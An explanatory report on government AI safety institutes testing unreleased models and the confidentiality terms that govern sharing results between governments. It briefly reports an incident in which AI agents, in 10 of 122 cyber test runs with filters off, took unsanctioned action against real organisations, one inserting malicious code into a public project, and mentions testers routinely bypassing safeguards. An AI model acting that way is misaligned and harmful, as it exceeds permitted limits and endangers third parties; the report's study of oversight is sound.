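# Sharing confidential AI model access and test results between governments

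## What do governments learn from testing unreleased AI models, and why share it?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, mainly for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Britain's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and most documents about its testing still use that name. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page.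 The change follows an executive order of September 2026 that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage.

Much of the work concerns unreleased models, which the developer has not made available to the public, whether or not it plans to. The developer grants pre-deployment access (permission to test before release), and the institute tests the model and tells the developer what it found. The government then knows things about the model that few people outside the company know. What it could share with other governments depends on how the institute ran the test and what the test produced.

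### How a test runs

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes how staff design and review their experiments and draft the report before the model arrives, including the kind of headline statement they expect to make. They call this preregistration, a scientific term for fixing a study's methods before seeing the data. They do this because a launch may be close, leaving little time to check quality once testing has started.

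The developer then opens access. AISI asks for the version that customers will get and a "helpful only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to switch the developer's filters on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on examples AISI chooses). It asks to talk regularly with the company's own testers and see their internal results. A version with its refusals or filters weakened or removed is called a reduced-safeguard model. Testers want one because a refusal doesn't show what the model could do for somebody who got past it. In the United States, too, developers "frequently" supply such models, according to NIST's May 2026 statement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

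AISI's testing plan starts with automated question sets and tasks, which take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and the write-up. If the results are worrying or surprising, staff spend another week or two devising prompts and new attacks by hand. If the model shows a large jump in ability, specialists probe it for several weeks, sometimes with studies of how much better people do at a task with the model's help. In 2024 AISI called this scheme a work in progress. The tests have since grown more ambitious. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes models completing a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker 20 hours.

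Government testers share their findings with the developer, ideally in time to fix weak safeguards before release, and with others in government. According to NIST, evaluators from other US agencies may take part in CAISI's tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. AISI publishes some of its research, but The New York Times reports that it keeps much of it private, for certain agencies and companies.

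Developers may never release some models to the public, keeping them instead for their own research and engineering. Institutes increasingly treat these models as a separate risk. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". Outsiders would have no public release to test, so a government's confidential results could be the only independent evidence about such a model.

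### What the government holds afterwards

After testing a model, a government may hold anything from reusable software to a working copy of the model. The table lists these materials roughly from least to most sensitive.

| Material | What it consists of | What a leak would give away |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and tools | Testing software, standards for running and reporting tests | Little, since institutes publish much of it |
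| Summary results | A short statement of what a test found | How far a developer has got, if the model is still secret |
| Test records | Prompts, model outputs, settings and scores | Harmful answers and the prompts that produced them |
| Test questions | Tasks and their answers | Dangerous knowledge, and the future usefulness of the test |
| Developers' internal documents | The company's own results, safeguard plans, technical details | Trade secrets and weak points |
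| Live access | A connection to the running model | Use of the unreleased model itself |
| Reduced-safeguard versions | A connection to a model with refusals or filters off | The same abilities with less to stop misuse |
| Model weights | The numbers that make up the model | A copy that nobody can recall |

The order is not strict. "Methods" includes Inspect, the testing software that AISI gives away, but it also includes elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. A good elicitation technique can also show people how to misuse a model. A one-line summary reporting that a model can attack a particular kind of system could be more sensitive than a long record of harmless chemistry questions.

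Test questions are unusual because the secret belongs to the institute. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a July 2026 post from the Canadian ministry that houses Canada's institute, gives two reasons for guarding them. Some contain detailed answers about weapons or cyberattacks. Others are harmless, but once published they may end up in the training data of later models, which would then be tested on questions they were trained on. The post recommends holding back a large share of any test set and telling others how it was built and checked. AISI has the same worry about developers and seeks guarantees that they will not log its queries. So even if a developer consents to sharing, the institute has its own reasons to withhold the questions and the records that contain them.

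Institutes may seldom get access to a model's weights. AISI's published list of what it needs for a good test does not include them, since a developer can offer fine-tuning through an interface without sharing the weights. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained.

Access to models with reduced safeguards, by contrast, is routine, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) learned in July 2026 that such models are hard to host. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber test in which staff had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations; one tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. The investigation found no resulting harm. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and,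 according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), resumed most of its testing around the start of October. A government that wanted the same access for a partner would have to ask whether the partner could contain such a model as well as keep a secret.

### The Network, and why access sits in two capitals

The group that links the institutes (the Network) has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US commerce secretary launched it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,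 with Britain as coordinator. The UK government announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

So far, members have mostly used the Network to agree on methods. Its first joint guidance, finished in July 2026, covers how to choose benchmarks, elicit abilities and keep comparable results, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). What evaluators should share was still an open question, which is why Canada's institute wrote its post.

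Access to unreleased models is spread far less evenly than membership of the Network. Nearly all the leading developers in the Network's countries are American, and the US government has named CAISI as industry's main point of contact for testing. The UK's position depends on money, expertise and goodwill. Its AISI has about 100 staff and £360 million of government backing, while CAISI is to receive about $10 million this year. The funding figures cover different periods, but The New York Times calls AISI the larger and better funded of the two. AISI was also the only government organisation outside the United States to get Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing in April 2026, when the company withheld the model from the public because of its hacking ability.

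AISI's access to unreleased models is not secure, because it has no legal power to make a company hand one over (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). The US government asked American developers to stop sharing new models with AISI before release, then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

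### Reasons to share, and reasons not to

The simplest argument for sharing is that it avoids duplicated work. Few specialists can test whether a model would help with bioweapons, and a thorough test occupies them for weeks. Ten institutes repeating one another's work would also burden the developers. CSIS expects economies of scale from dividing the labour. The argument is stronger for sharing tools than for sharing results, though. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns of a research "monoculture", because in a young science some repetition helps teams catch one another's mistakes.

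The more important reason to share results is to warn other countries. A model that finds flaws in widely used software is a problem for every country that runs the software, and most of those countries had no part in testing the model. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) argue in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that shared results would keep all the institutes informed even if only some of them could test the models. Thurnherr adds that countries with privileged knowledge earn trust by sharing it, and that governments that agree about the risks are less likely to undercut each other's safety standards.

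But developers can refuse testing, and Adan and colleagues write that companies may be less willing to sign a voluntary testing agreement if they know the results will be shared more widely. Thurnherr expects a company that loses trust in an institute to withhold information. Every additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. Even a leaked result that contains no trade secret can help a rival by pointing to a line of research the rival had not thought promising. Some findings, such as those on cyberattacks, bear on national security, and a government may not want to share them with all nine other members.

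Thurnherr reasons from incentives and gives no example of a developer withdrawing access because an institute shared too much. But the worry is hard to dismiss while access depends on developers' goodwill. It also applies to the countries that want the results, because if AISI lost its access, it would have nothing to pass on. Other governments gain most from a warning before a model is released, which is also when a leak would hurt the developer most.

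### Thurnherr's three tiers

Thurnherr's paper, written as the Network was starting up, proposes sorting information that would be useful to share by whether it might be proprietary and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or damage national security. If neither is the case, AISI and its American counterpart should share it with the Network by default. If either is clearly the case, they should withhold it from the Network for now, though sharing it bilaterally with a trusted ally may still make sense. If the answer is unclear, they should decide case by case.

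Thurnherr's "No Brainers" tier, which is shared by default, covers lessons about running an institute, standards for testing and risk management, testing software, and definitions of an AI incident. The "Gray Area" covers preliminary research, forecasts of future models' abilities, detailed testing methods, and test results for models already available to the public. "High Trust" information includes pre-deployment access, weights and other proprietary details, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, and test results shared before a model's release.

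The same result therefore moves to a less sensitive tier when the model is released. Before release, a statement that a model is unusually good at finding software flaws reveals an unannounced advance to competitors and rival states. After release, anyone with an account can start to test this for themselves, so secrecy matters less and the developer has less reason to resent disclosure. Thurnherr still does not place the result in the default sharing tier, because a detailed report can still damage relations with the company.

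A model's release date is a less precise dividing line in 2026 than it seemed when Thurnherr wrote. AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, even though the public could not use it. The announcement had already had some of the effects of a release. A release also gives the public access only to the version on sale. Results from a version with reduced safeguards describe something outsiders still cannot test, and may stay sensitive for as long as the public version's filters hold. A model kept for internal use has no release date, so under Thurnherr's scheme its results would stay in the top tier indefinitely, however useful they might be to other governments.

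Sources also disagree about how far to trust the Network. Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share detailed methods for eliciting dangerous abilities. The ISED post is more open and lists the Network's members among the trustworthy parties to whom an evaluator could securely send even jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards).

Thurnherr expected the framework to need frequent revision and listed changes that could make it outdated. The British and American institutes might lose their information advantage. The Network might change its structure, lose participants or gain new institutes. Either government might give its institute power to compel disclosure, which would make developers' goodwill less important. By late 2026 the Network had a new name and a coordinator but the same ten members, and AISI still could not compel developers to disclose information.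 Britain, at least, came closer to losing its information advantage during the months when the US government's request to American developers was in effect.

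## What have governments shared with each other so far?

Members of the Network have widely shared testing methods and records of joint tests, almost all on models that anyone can download. Governments have shared findings about unreleased models much less. In the best-documented case, Britain and the United States jointly tested two models in late 2024, and each government had its own access to both.

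### What the Network's members promised

The passage CSIS quotes from the Network's founding document, the Seoul Statement of May 2024, gives a scientific aim, to "accelerate the advancement of the science of AI safety". The commitment to share came at the members' first meeting, in San Francisco that November. According to Thurnherr, it covered research findings, technical tools, results from their domestic evaluations and ways of interpreting tests, all "as appropriate".

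That qualification lets each member decide what to share. The promise could cover a British or American test of an unreleased model, but a member could withhold every such result without breaking the promise.

Members have since done little to define the phrase more narrowly. After meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they published a list of points they agreed on, such as stating an evaluation's purpose and reporting its uncertainties. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they left open what evaluators should share but expected less difficulty with harmless abilities, such as those measured by public benchmarks (standard question sets for comparing models). The American announcement of the same list, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), had a more national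 tone, stating that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network.

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished guidance in July 2026 that leaves out the difficult kinds of testing. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers how outside evaluators should run existing tests that a computer can grade. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps using software tools), or studies of how much a model helps a person do something. It also leaves out how to build new tests and interpret results. These are probably the areas where most members have the most to learn from AISI and CAISI. The members plan to work on agents next, according to the AI Security Institute.

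### Three joint exercises

In the first joint exercise, a pilot in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. They used public benchmarks of school mathematics, reading comprehension and multilingual ability. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that some of these were probably too easy to distinguish between good models. The members wanted to learn how to run a test together, and they found, among other things, that three competent teams can easily get different results.

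On the mathematics questions, the three institutes' scores differed by more than five percentage points, although all three had shown the model eight worked examples and the American and Singaporean teams had used the same eight. To find the cause, the institutes exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. The differences came from how each team's software extracted the answer from the model's text and how long a response it allowed. After the teams fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American score of 96.4%. On the reading test, the teams deliberately wrote different instructions. The American team, which spent longer refining its instructions, got a score of 82.7 on the test's standard measure, compared with 73.3 for the British team.

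If such small choices can move a score by five or ten points, a government that relies on a partner's summary result needs to know what those choices were. The three institutes could resolve their disagreement because they were free to read each other's logs. Logs from tests of an unreleased model would contain its outputs, which the developer may not want the testing institute to share.

The second exercise, in February 2025, used two more downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. Members translated questions into ten languages, producing 6,000 new prompts, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. They also ran more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 longer cyber tasks on Mistral Large alone.

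Singapore ran the language tests for everyone on its own platform, wrote the guide for human reviewers and led the analysis. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Kenya worked on the results, but there is no record that it had direct access to either model or the right to repeat the evaluation. The paper classifies Kenya's role as "extractive collaboration", which seems a little harsh given that Kenya could have downloaded the models. Kenya also learned that the two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points, a finding of obvious local interest. But if members have so little control over a test of public models, they probably can't expect more control when the model is secret.

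Members shared test records most freely in the third exercise, on AI agents, which they finished in July 2025. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two strands. Singapore led the first, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that Singapore ran the main tests and gave the others guides for reviewing the results, while France and South Korea ran variations. Kenya had a larger part than before, contributing new tasks and tools along with France.

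AISI led the second strand, on cyberattacks. AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia each ran two public benchmarks on two open-source models, varying settings such as the number of attempts. Teams from Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Korea and the EU then analysed the transcripts, so records reached three institutes that had not run the tests. The transcripts revealed a problem that could not be seen in the scores. The agents had run into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their true success rates may have been higher. Method again affected the results, as one model became less accurate when testers increased the randomness of its output, while the other hardly changed.

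No published account describes a Network exercise on an unreleased model. The first two exercises used named models that were already public, and both models in the cyber strand were open source. The fraud strand is less clear, because the institutes withheld the names of the models behind its two agents and did not state whether they were on sale. One was closed-weight, meaning its developer keeps the weights private. It was probably an ordinary commercial model, since an exercise about methods had little need for an unreleased one.

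AISI does not list the United States among the participants in the agent exercise, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the full report on the language tests, does not list it either. If the United States did not take part, the country with most of the leading developers missed the exercises in which members shared the most.

### The US–UK tests of late 2024

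In April 2024, the UK and US signed a memorandum of understanding (a written statement of what governments intend to do together) in which they planned at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, according to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). Within eight months their institutes had gone further and tested two unreleased models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

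US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI had a limited period of access to Sonnet before its release on October 22 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. They gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release and published a joint report on November 19.

US AISI relied heavily on public material, including 40 published hacking challenges and a public set of biology questions. UK AISI used 47 hacking challenges, 32 of them private, and its own private tests of software engineering and reasoning. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives scores for these without revealing the tasks. Sonnet solved 36% of UK AISI's challenges at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, against 29% for the best model UK AISI compared it with. Both institutes reported that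 they could routinely get round the safeguards they tested, and UK AISI did so partly with private techniques.

AISI published none of its biology findings, but the American testers published theirs. Sonnet did worse than human experts on most of the multiple-choice questions, though it sometimes beat them when it could use biology software.

The o1 test was similar. According to US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the version they tested lacked some of the safety measures planned for the public release. It also had trouble using software tools, which the testers had to work around. The biology part of the report again contains only American results. Specialists from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency read transcripts from the American cyber tests, so test records spread further within the US government. The report does not mention any going abroad.

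The two institutes helped interpret each other's findings, so they almost certainly saw some of them. But neither report makes clear whether AISI gave the Americans its biology findings or private tasks, or whether the two exchanged full test records. Because both institutes could test the models themselves, they could cooperate a good deal without sharing much sensitive material. The tests are good evidence that two governments can examine the same secret model and compare findings, but much weaker evidence that either could pass a secret result to a government without its own access to the model.

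The arrangement also depended on the two governments' relations, as Washington's reported request to developers in 2026 later showed.

### Confidentiality, cost and legal force in the memoranda

Governments have published some of their memoranda in full and others only in summary. The clearest confidentiality terms are in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026). Each side is to treat what the other supplies as confidential, including anything said in conversation. The usual exceptions apply, such as information that is already public or that the recipient worked out for itself.

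A recipient that intends to disclose something "will seek to provide reasonable notice" to the supplier, and will tell the third party that the information is confidential. It does not need the supplier's consent, so the supplier has less protection than under originator control, which requires that consent before information is passed on. A developer whose test results Canada had shared with Australia might learn of a planned disclosure only if the Canadian government chose to tell it.

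The memorandum does not authorise the two departments to share anything with a government security classification, and they do not intend to share personal information under it. A developer's trade secrets are unclassified unless a government classifies them, so officials could in principle exchange them as ordinary confidential information. The departments would handle any intellectual property questions separately, for instance through non-disclosure agreements. Each side pays its own costs, and the two would settle any dispute by talking, without going to court. The memorandum creates no legally binding rights, so it would not itself offer a legal remedy if one side leaked the other's information.

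The published summary of the 2024 US–UK memorandum contains no confidentiality clause, but the two institutes intend to share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The memorandum therefore does not release AISI from any promise of secrecy it has made to a developer. The Australia–Canada text makes exchanges subject to domestic law, policy and international obligations, but that clause does not mention contracts.

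The two governments addressed the subject again in September 2025, in a wider technology deal covering AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, they say they intend CAISI and AISI to improve their understanding of the most advanced models' abilities and to exchange staff. The full text is public and has no clause on confidential information. The memorandum is not legally binding and commits neither side to spend money.

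The public has only official descriptions of the UK–Australia memorandum of May 2026. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) says the two countries aim to share information and expertise on emerging AI capabilities and risks, and to do joint research. It does not mention confidentiality, cost or legal force, so outsiders cannot tell whether Australia would need Britain's consent to pass on shared information or would only have to give notice, as under its memorandum with Canada.

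In October 2026, Britain and Canada announced in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) that they plan to share more, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The two governments will also explore coordinated evaluations. The announcement suggests they want a more secure route than the Network for their most sensitive findings, but it gives no examples of what they have sent or will send.

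### Publication

A government can also inform all the others at once by publishing what it knows. UK AISI has tested leading models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* is its first public analysis of the trends. According to the report, models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. A government with no access to unreleased models can use a figure like that for planning, and an average reveals little about any one company.

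Attackers can also read published test reports. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. A published report has to be safe for the public to see, which rules out much of what a foreign testing team would need to check the work. Published reports may also come late. Other governments that relied on the joint Sonnet report got it four weeks after the model went on sale, although AISI released its findings on Mythos more quickly.

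### What went where

None of these published accounts describes a government giving another live access to an unreleased model, a version with reduced safeguards, or model weights. None describes a government without access receiving a secret result before release. Such exchanges may have happened, since officials would have little reason to announce them and the Network's promise does not require anyone to report what they share. The table includes two channels that governments have announced without disclosing what they have shared through them.

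| Item | Channel | Recipients | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on automated tests | Network guidance, 2026 | Everyone | Any advice members exchange privately on the topics they left out |
| Code and logs from tests of Llama 3.1 405B | Network pilot, 2024 | American, British and Singaporean institutes | Whether other members saw the full logs |
| Results from language tests of two downloadable models | Second Network exercise, 2025 | Participating institutes | Whether Kenya could have repeated the tests |
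| Transcripts of cyber tests on two open-source models | Third Network exercise, 2025 | Institutes in Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and South Korea | The models' names |
| Findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | US–UK joint tests, 2024 | The two institutes and the developers; later everyone, in part | AISI's biology findings on Sonnet, and whether private tasks or full test records changed hands |
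| Information on AI capabilities and risks | UK–Australia memorandum, 2026 | The two institutes | The confidentiality terms, and anything shared so far |
| Sensitive reporting | Five Eyes channels, under the 2026 UK–Canada partnership | Britain and Canada | What the reports contain, and whether they include test results |
| Trends across many models | AISI's public report | Everyone | The test records behind the averages |

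## What do developers' testing agreements let a government pass on?

An institute that wants to tell another government about an unreleased model first has to check what it promised the developer. CAISI and AISI get their access through agreements with individual companies. The public announcements of these agreements cover access and research but include almost nothing about confidentiality. It is unclear whether any outsider has obtained the full text of an agreement, for example through a freedom of information request. But confidentiality clauses tend to follow a common pattern, so it is possible to work out what different wordings would allow.

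### The American agreements

The US institute announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They set terms for access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies "in close collaboration with its partners at the U.K. AI Safety Institute", so OpenAI and Anthropic must have expected some of its findings to reach Britain. The two institutes were still working together a year later, when NIST (2025) reported that CAISI had evaluated both companies' systems with AISI and that the companies had published the resulting security improvements.

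CAISI later renegotiated both agreements and in May 2026 announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Officials from other agencies who take part in the tests give feedback through CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from across the US government. NIST's announcement says the agreements "support information-sharing" but does not explain who may share what with whom. The same sentence also mentions product improvements and understanding "in government", so it probably refers to sharing between the companies and US agencies. The announcement does not mention AISI or any other foreign institute. CAISI may still have permission to share with Britain, but there is less public evidence of it than in 2024.

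A separate channel followed in June 2026, when President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets a developer give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The access is subject to confidentiality, use and nondisclosure requirements. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this puts an intelligence agency in charge instead of a civilian body such as NIST.

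Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together, so a developer has some say over who gets early access. The order does not define "trusted partner" or mention allied governments. The framework might, but the administration did not plan to publish it or the list of partners, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Officials finished the framework in August but had not released it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

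### AISI's agreements

Microsoft made agreements with both institutes in May 2026. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that the company and AISI will study how to test high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them, and how conversational AI affects users in sensitive situations. Microsoft also plans to work with other countries' institutes, sharing its priorities and testing methods through the Network.

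ITPro reports that Google and xAI are among the companies giving models to both governments, although NIST's announcement covers only CAISI. ITPro does not describe the confidentiality terms of any of these arrangements. AISI must also have terms with Anthropic and OpenAI, since it has tested unreleased models from both. The 2024 US–UK memorandum mentions contracts, which suggests that the two governments expected at least some binding promises to limit what they could exchange.

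### Are the agreements legally binding?

NIST called the 2024 agreements memoranda of understanding (MOUs). *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes this form as not legally binding. The renegotiated versions seem to have the same form. A spokesperson said in May 2026 that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST calls the other three "agreements", which leaves their legal form unclear.

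A document's title doesn't determine whether it is binding. A memorandum can contain binding clauses, or the parties can sign a separate non-disclosure agreement. A company would probably insist on one or the other before handing over its most valuable unreleased product.

The agreements could also be cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), in which a federal laboratory and an outside partner pool resources for research under section 3710a of title 15 of the US Code. CAISI signed one in March 2026 with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for running tests on confidential data or models. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) uses the term in its title, but NIST's announcements about the developers do not use it. The developers' agreements are probably not CRADAs, then, though the press releases are too short to rule this out.

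The difference matters because, under a CRADA, an agency must not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtained from its partner, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §3710a*. The statute lets the agency protect comparable information that the research produces for up to five years. A developer's technical documents would therefore have stronger protection than CAISI's own test scores. If the agreements are only memoranda, developers have to rely on other trade secret laws, any separate contract and the institute's wish to keep their cooperation.

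### How a confidentiality clause works

An official who wants to pass something on first checks how the agreement defines confidential information. The definition may cover everything the developer supplies or only what the developer marks as secret, with the usual exceptions for public information and independently developed work. Test results are hard to classify because the institute writes the prompts and calculates the scores, but the developer's model produces the outputs. If the definition includes anything "derived from" access to the model, the institute's own conclusions are confidential too. A narrower definition might let the institute report a conclusion while withholding the outputs behind it.

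If the information is confidential, the official checks who may receive it. The agreement might allow sharing with the institute's staff, its contractors, its whole government or a list of foreign institutes. The wording can matter even for sharing within one government. CAISI staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An agreement that limited test results to CAISI, rather than to "the US government", would restrict what staff could report to that office. Neither wording would let them send the results to the Canadian government.

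An agreement may also limit what a permitted recipient can use the information for. In March 2025, for example, AI developers agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists nine permitted uses, including testing models and improving safeguards, and limits them to safety and security. The six companies in the pilot include direct competitors such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If they will tell one another about dangerous capabilities on these terms, they might let an institute tell Canada. But each company decides what to tell the others, whereas an institute with a general right to share would make that decision for them. The Forum is still exploring how to share with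 governments, and it warns that companies share less when they fear regulatory penalties.

If the intended recipient or purpose is not on the list, the institute needs the developer's consent. How much power this gives the developer depends on the terms. The agreement might require written consent for each disclosure, or the developer might have approved a category of disclosures in advance. The agreement could forbid the developer from refusing unreasonably, or treat silence as consent after two days. Without a deadline, the developer can block a warning by taking too long to answer.

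Testing agreements usually have a separate rule for publication. The institute sends the developer a draft, and the developer may ask it to remove secrets. The institute can publish after the comment period if the developer only has a right to comment, but it may never be able to publish if the developer has a veto. Depending on the wording, the rule might not cover a private message to another government.

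Most agreements allow disclosure that a court or statute requires, as long as the institute tells the developer in time to object. A request from an allied government doesn't count as a legal requirement. But once the ally holds the information, its own disclosure laws apply, so the developer may want the ally to promise the same notice.

When the test is over, the institute may have to return or destroy what it received. That reduces the risk of a leak, but it can also prevent later sharing. If the institute has deleted the test record, it can't show a partner how it reached its conclusion. If it has already sent copies abroad, it has to get the partner to delete them too. The duty of secrecy normally continues after the files are gone, because officials still remember what they saw.

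### A hypothetical warning to Canada

In a hypothetical case, AISI is testing an American company's model a week before release and finds that the model can break into the control software of a common type of water-treatment plant. Canada has many of these plants, and AISI wants to warn the Canadian government. Classification rules, export controls and other laws don't prevent the warning, so only AISI's agreement with the company matters.

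Suppose first that the agreement lets AISI share findings with "government partners". AISI may be able to send the warning the same day, but it has to know whether the phrase means other British departments, CAISI or every member of the Network. Even if Canada is included, the agreement might let partners use findings only for research on testing. Canada's institute could then study the result but could not alert the water companies. AISI would probably also need Canada to promise at least as much secrecy as AISI had promised the developer. Canada's memorandum with Australia only requires a recipient to try to give notice before disclosing something. Those terms would be too weak if AISI had promised not to disclose anything without consent.

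If the agreement requires consent, AISI has to ask the company. The company might agree within an hour, since an attack using its model would be a disaster for it too. It might also refuse because the warning would reveal what an unannounced model can do, or its lawyers might not decide before the week is over. AISI could make agreement easier by asking to send only a short message that names the vulnerable software, but not the company or the prompts. That would tell Canada most of what it needs. AISI could also ask the company to warn Canada itself, or to delay the release.

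If the company refuses all of this, AISI has to check how the agreement defines confidential information. The flaw is in another firm's software, and AISI might be able to report it without mentioning that an AI model found it. AISI would probably be free to do so if the agreement protected only the information the developer supplied, but the flaw would be confidential if the agreement covered everything AISI learned through its access.

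An exception for urgent danger would let AISI warn Canada without the company's consent, probably on condition that it disclosed no more than necessary and told the company promptly. The company could dispute the urgency, arguing that nobody can misuse an unreleased model and that it still has a week to improve the safeguards. AISI could reply that the water companies need that week to fix their software. The company would have the better case if the exception covered only an "immediate threat to life", and AISI would have the better case if it covered serious harm likely to follow release.

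It also matters who decides whether a danger is urgent. If AISI needs only reasonable grounds for believing that it is, AISI can send the warning and argue with the company afterwards, but if the company has to agree, the exception still depends on the company's consent.

### Can the developer withhold its next model?

Even a permissive agreement may not help much if the developer can retaliate. While testing is voluntary, a company that disliked how AISI had used its permission could refuse to supply its next model, or supply it late and without a reduced-safeguard version. Anticipating this, AISI might ask for consent even where the agreement didn't require it. The company could also retaliate less openly by volunteering less information, since, as Thurnherr notes, an institute may not know what specific information to request.

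Developers seem to have bargaining power. The May draft of Trump's executive order would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows 30, which is much closer to what those officials wanted, though lobbying may not have been the only reason for the change.

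A developer that refused access would also lose useful help, because the institutes find problems that the company may have missed. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, told ITPro that testing for national security risks depends on expertise that only bodies like CAISI and AISI have. The fixes that OpenAI and Anthropic made after the institutes' tests suggest that the help is real, although companies do tend to praise their partners when announcing a partnership.

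Governments also have leverage as customers. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that large technology companies were pitching ideas in August 2026 to keep their federal contracts. But governments may find it hard to carry out a threat to stop buying. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to remove Anthropic from military work in a dispute over the safety limits it wanted in its government contracts. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reported that the NSA and other parts of the government kept working with the company. That dispute was about how the government could use Anthropic's products, and purchasing officials would probably care less about whether CAISI could send a test result to an ally.

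The threat of legislation may have more effect. James writes in *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that CAISI announced its May agreements a day after reports that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release. The companies had probably been negotiating for longer than a day, but the prospect of mandatory review could have made voluntary testing more attractive. The June order weakened the threat by ruling out the use of the testing framework to create a mandatory licensing or preclearance system.

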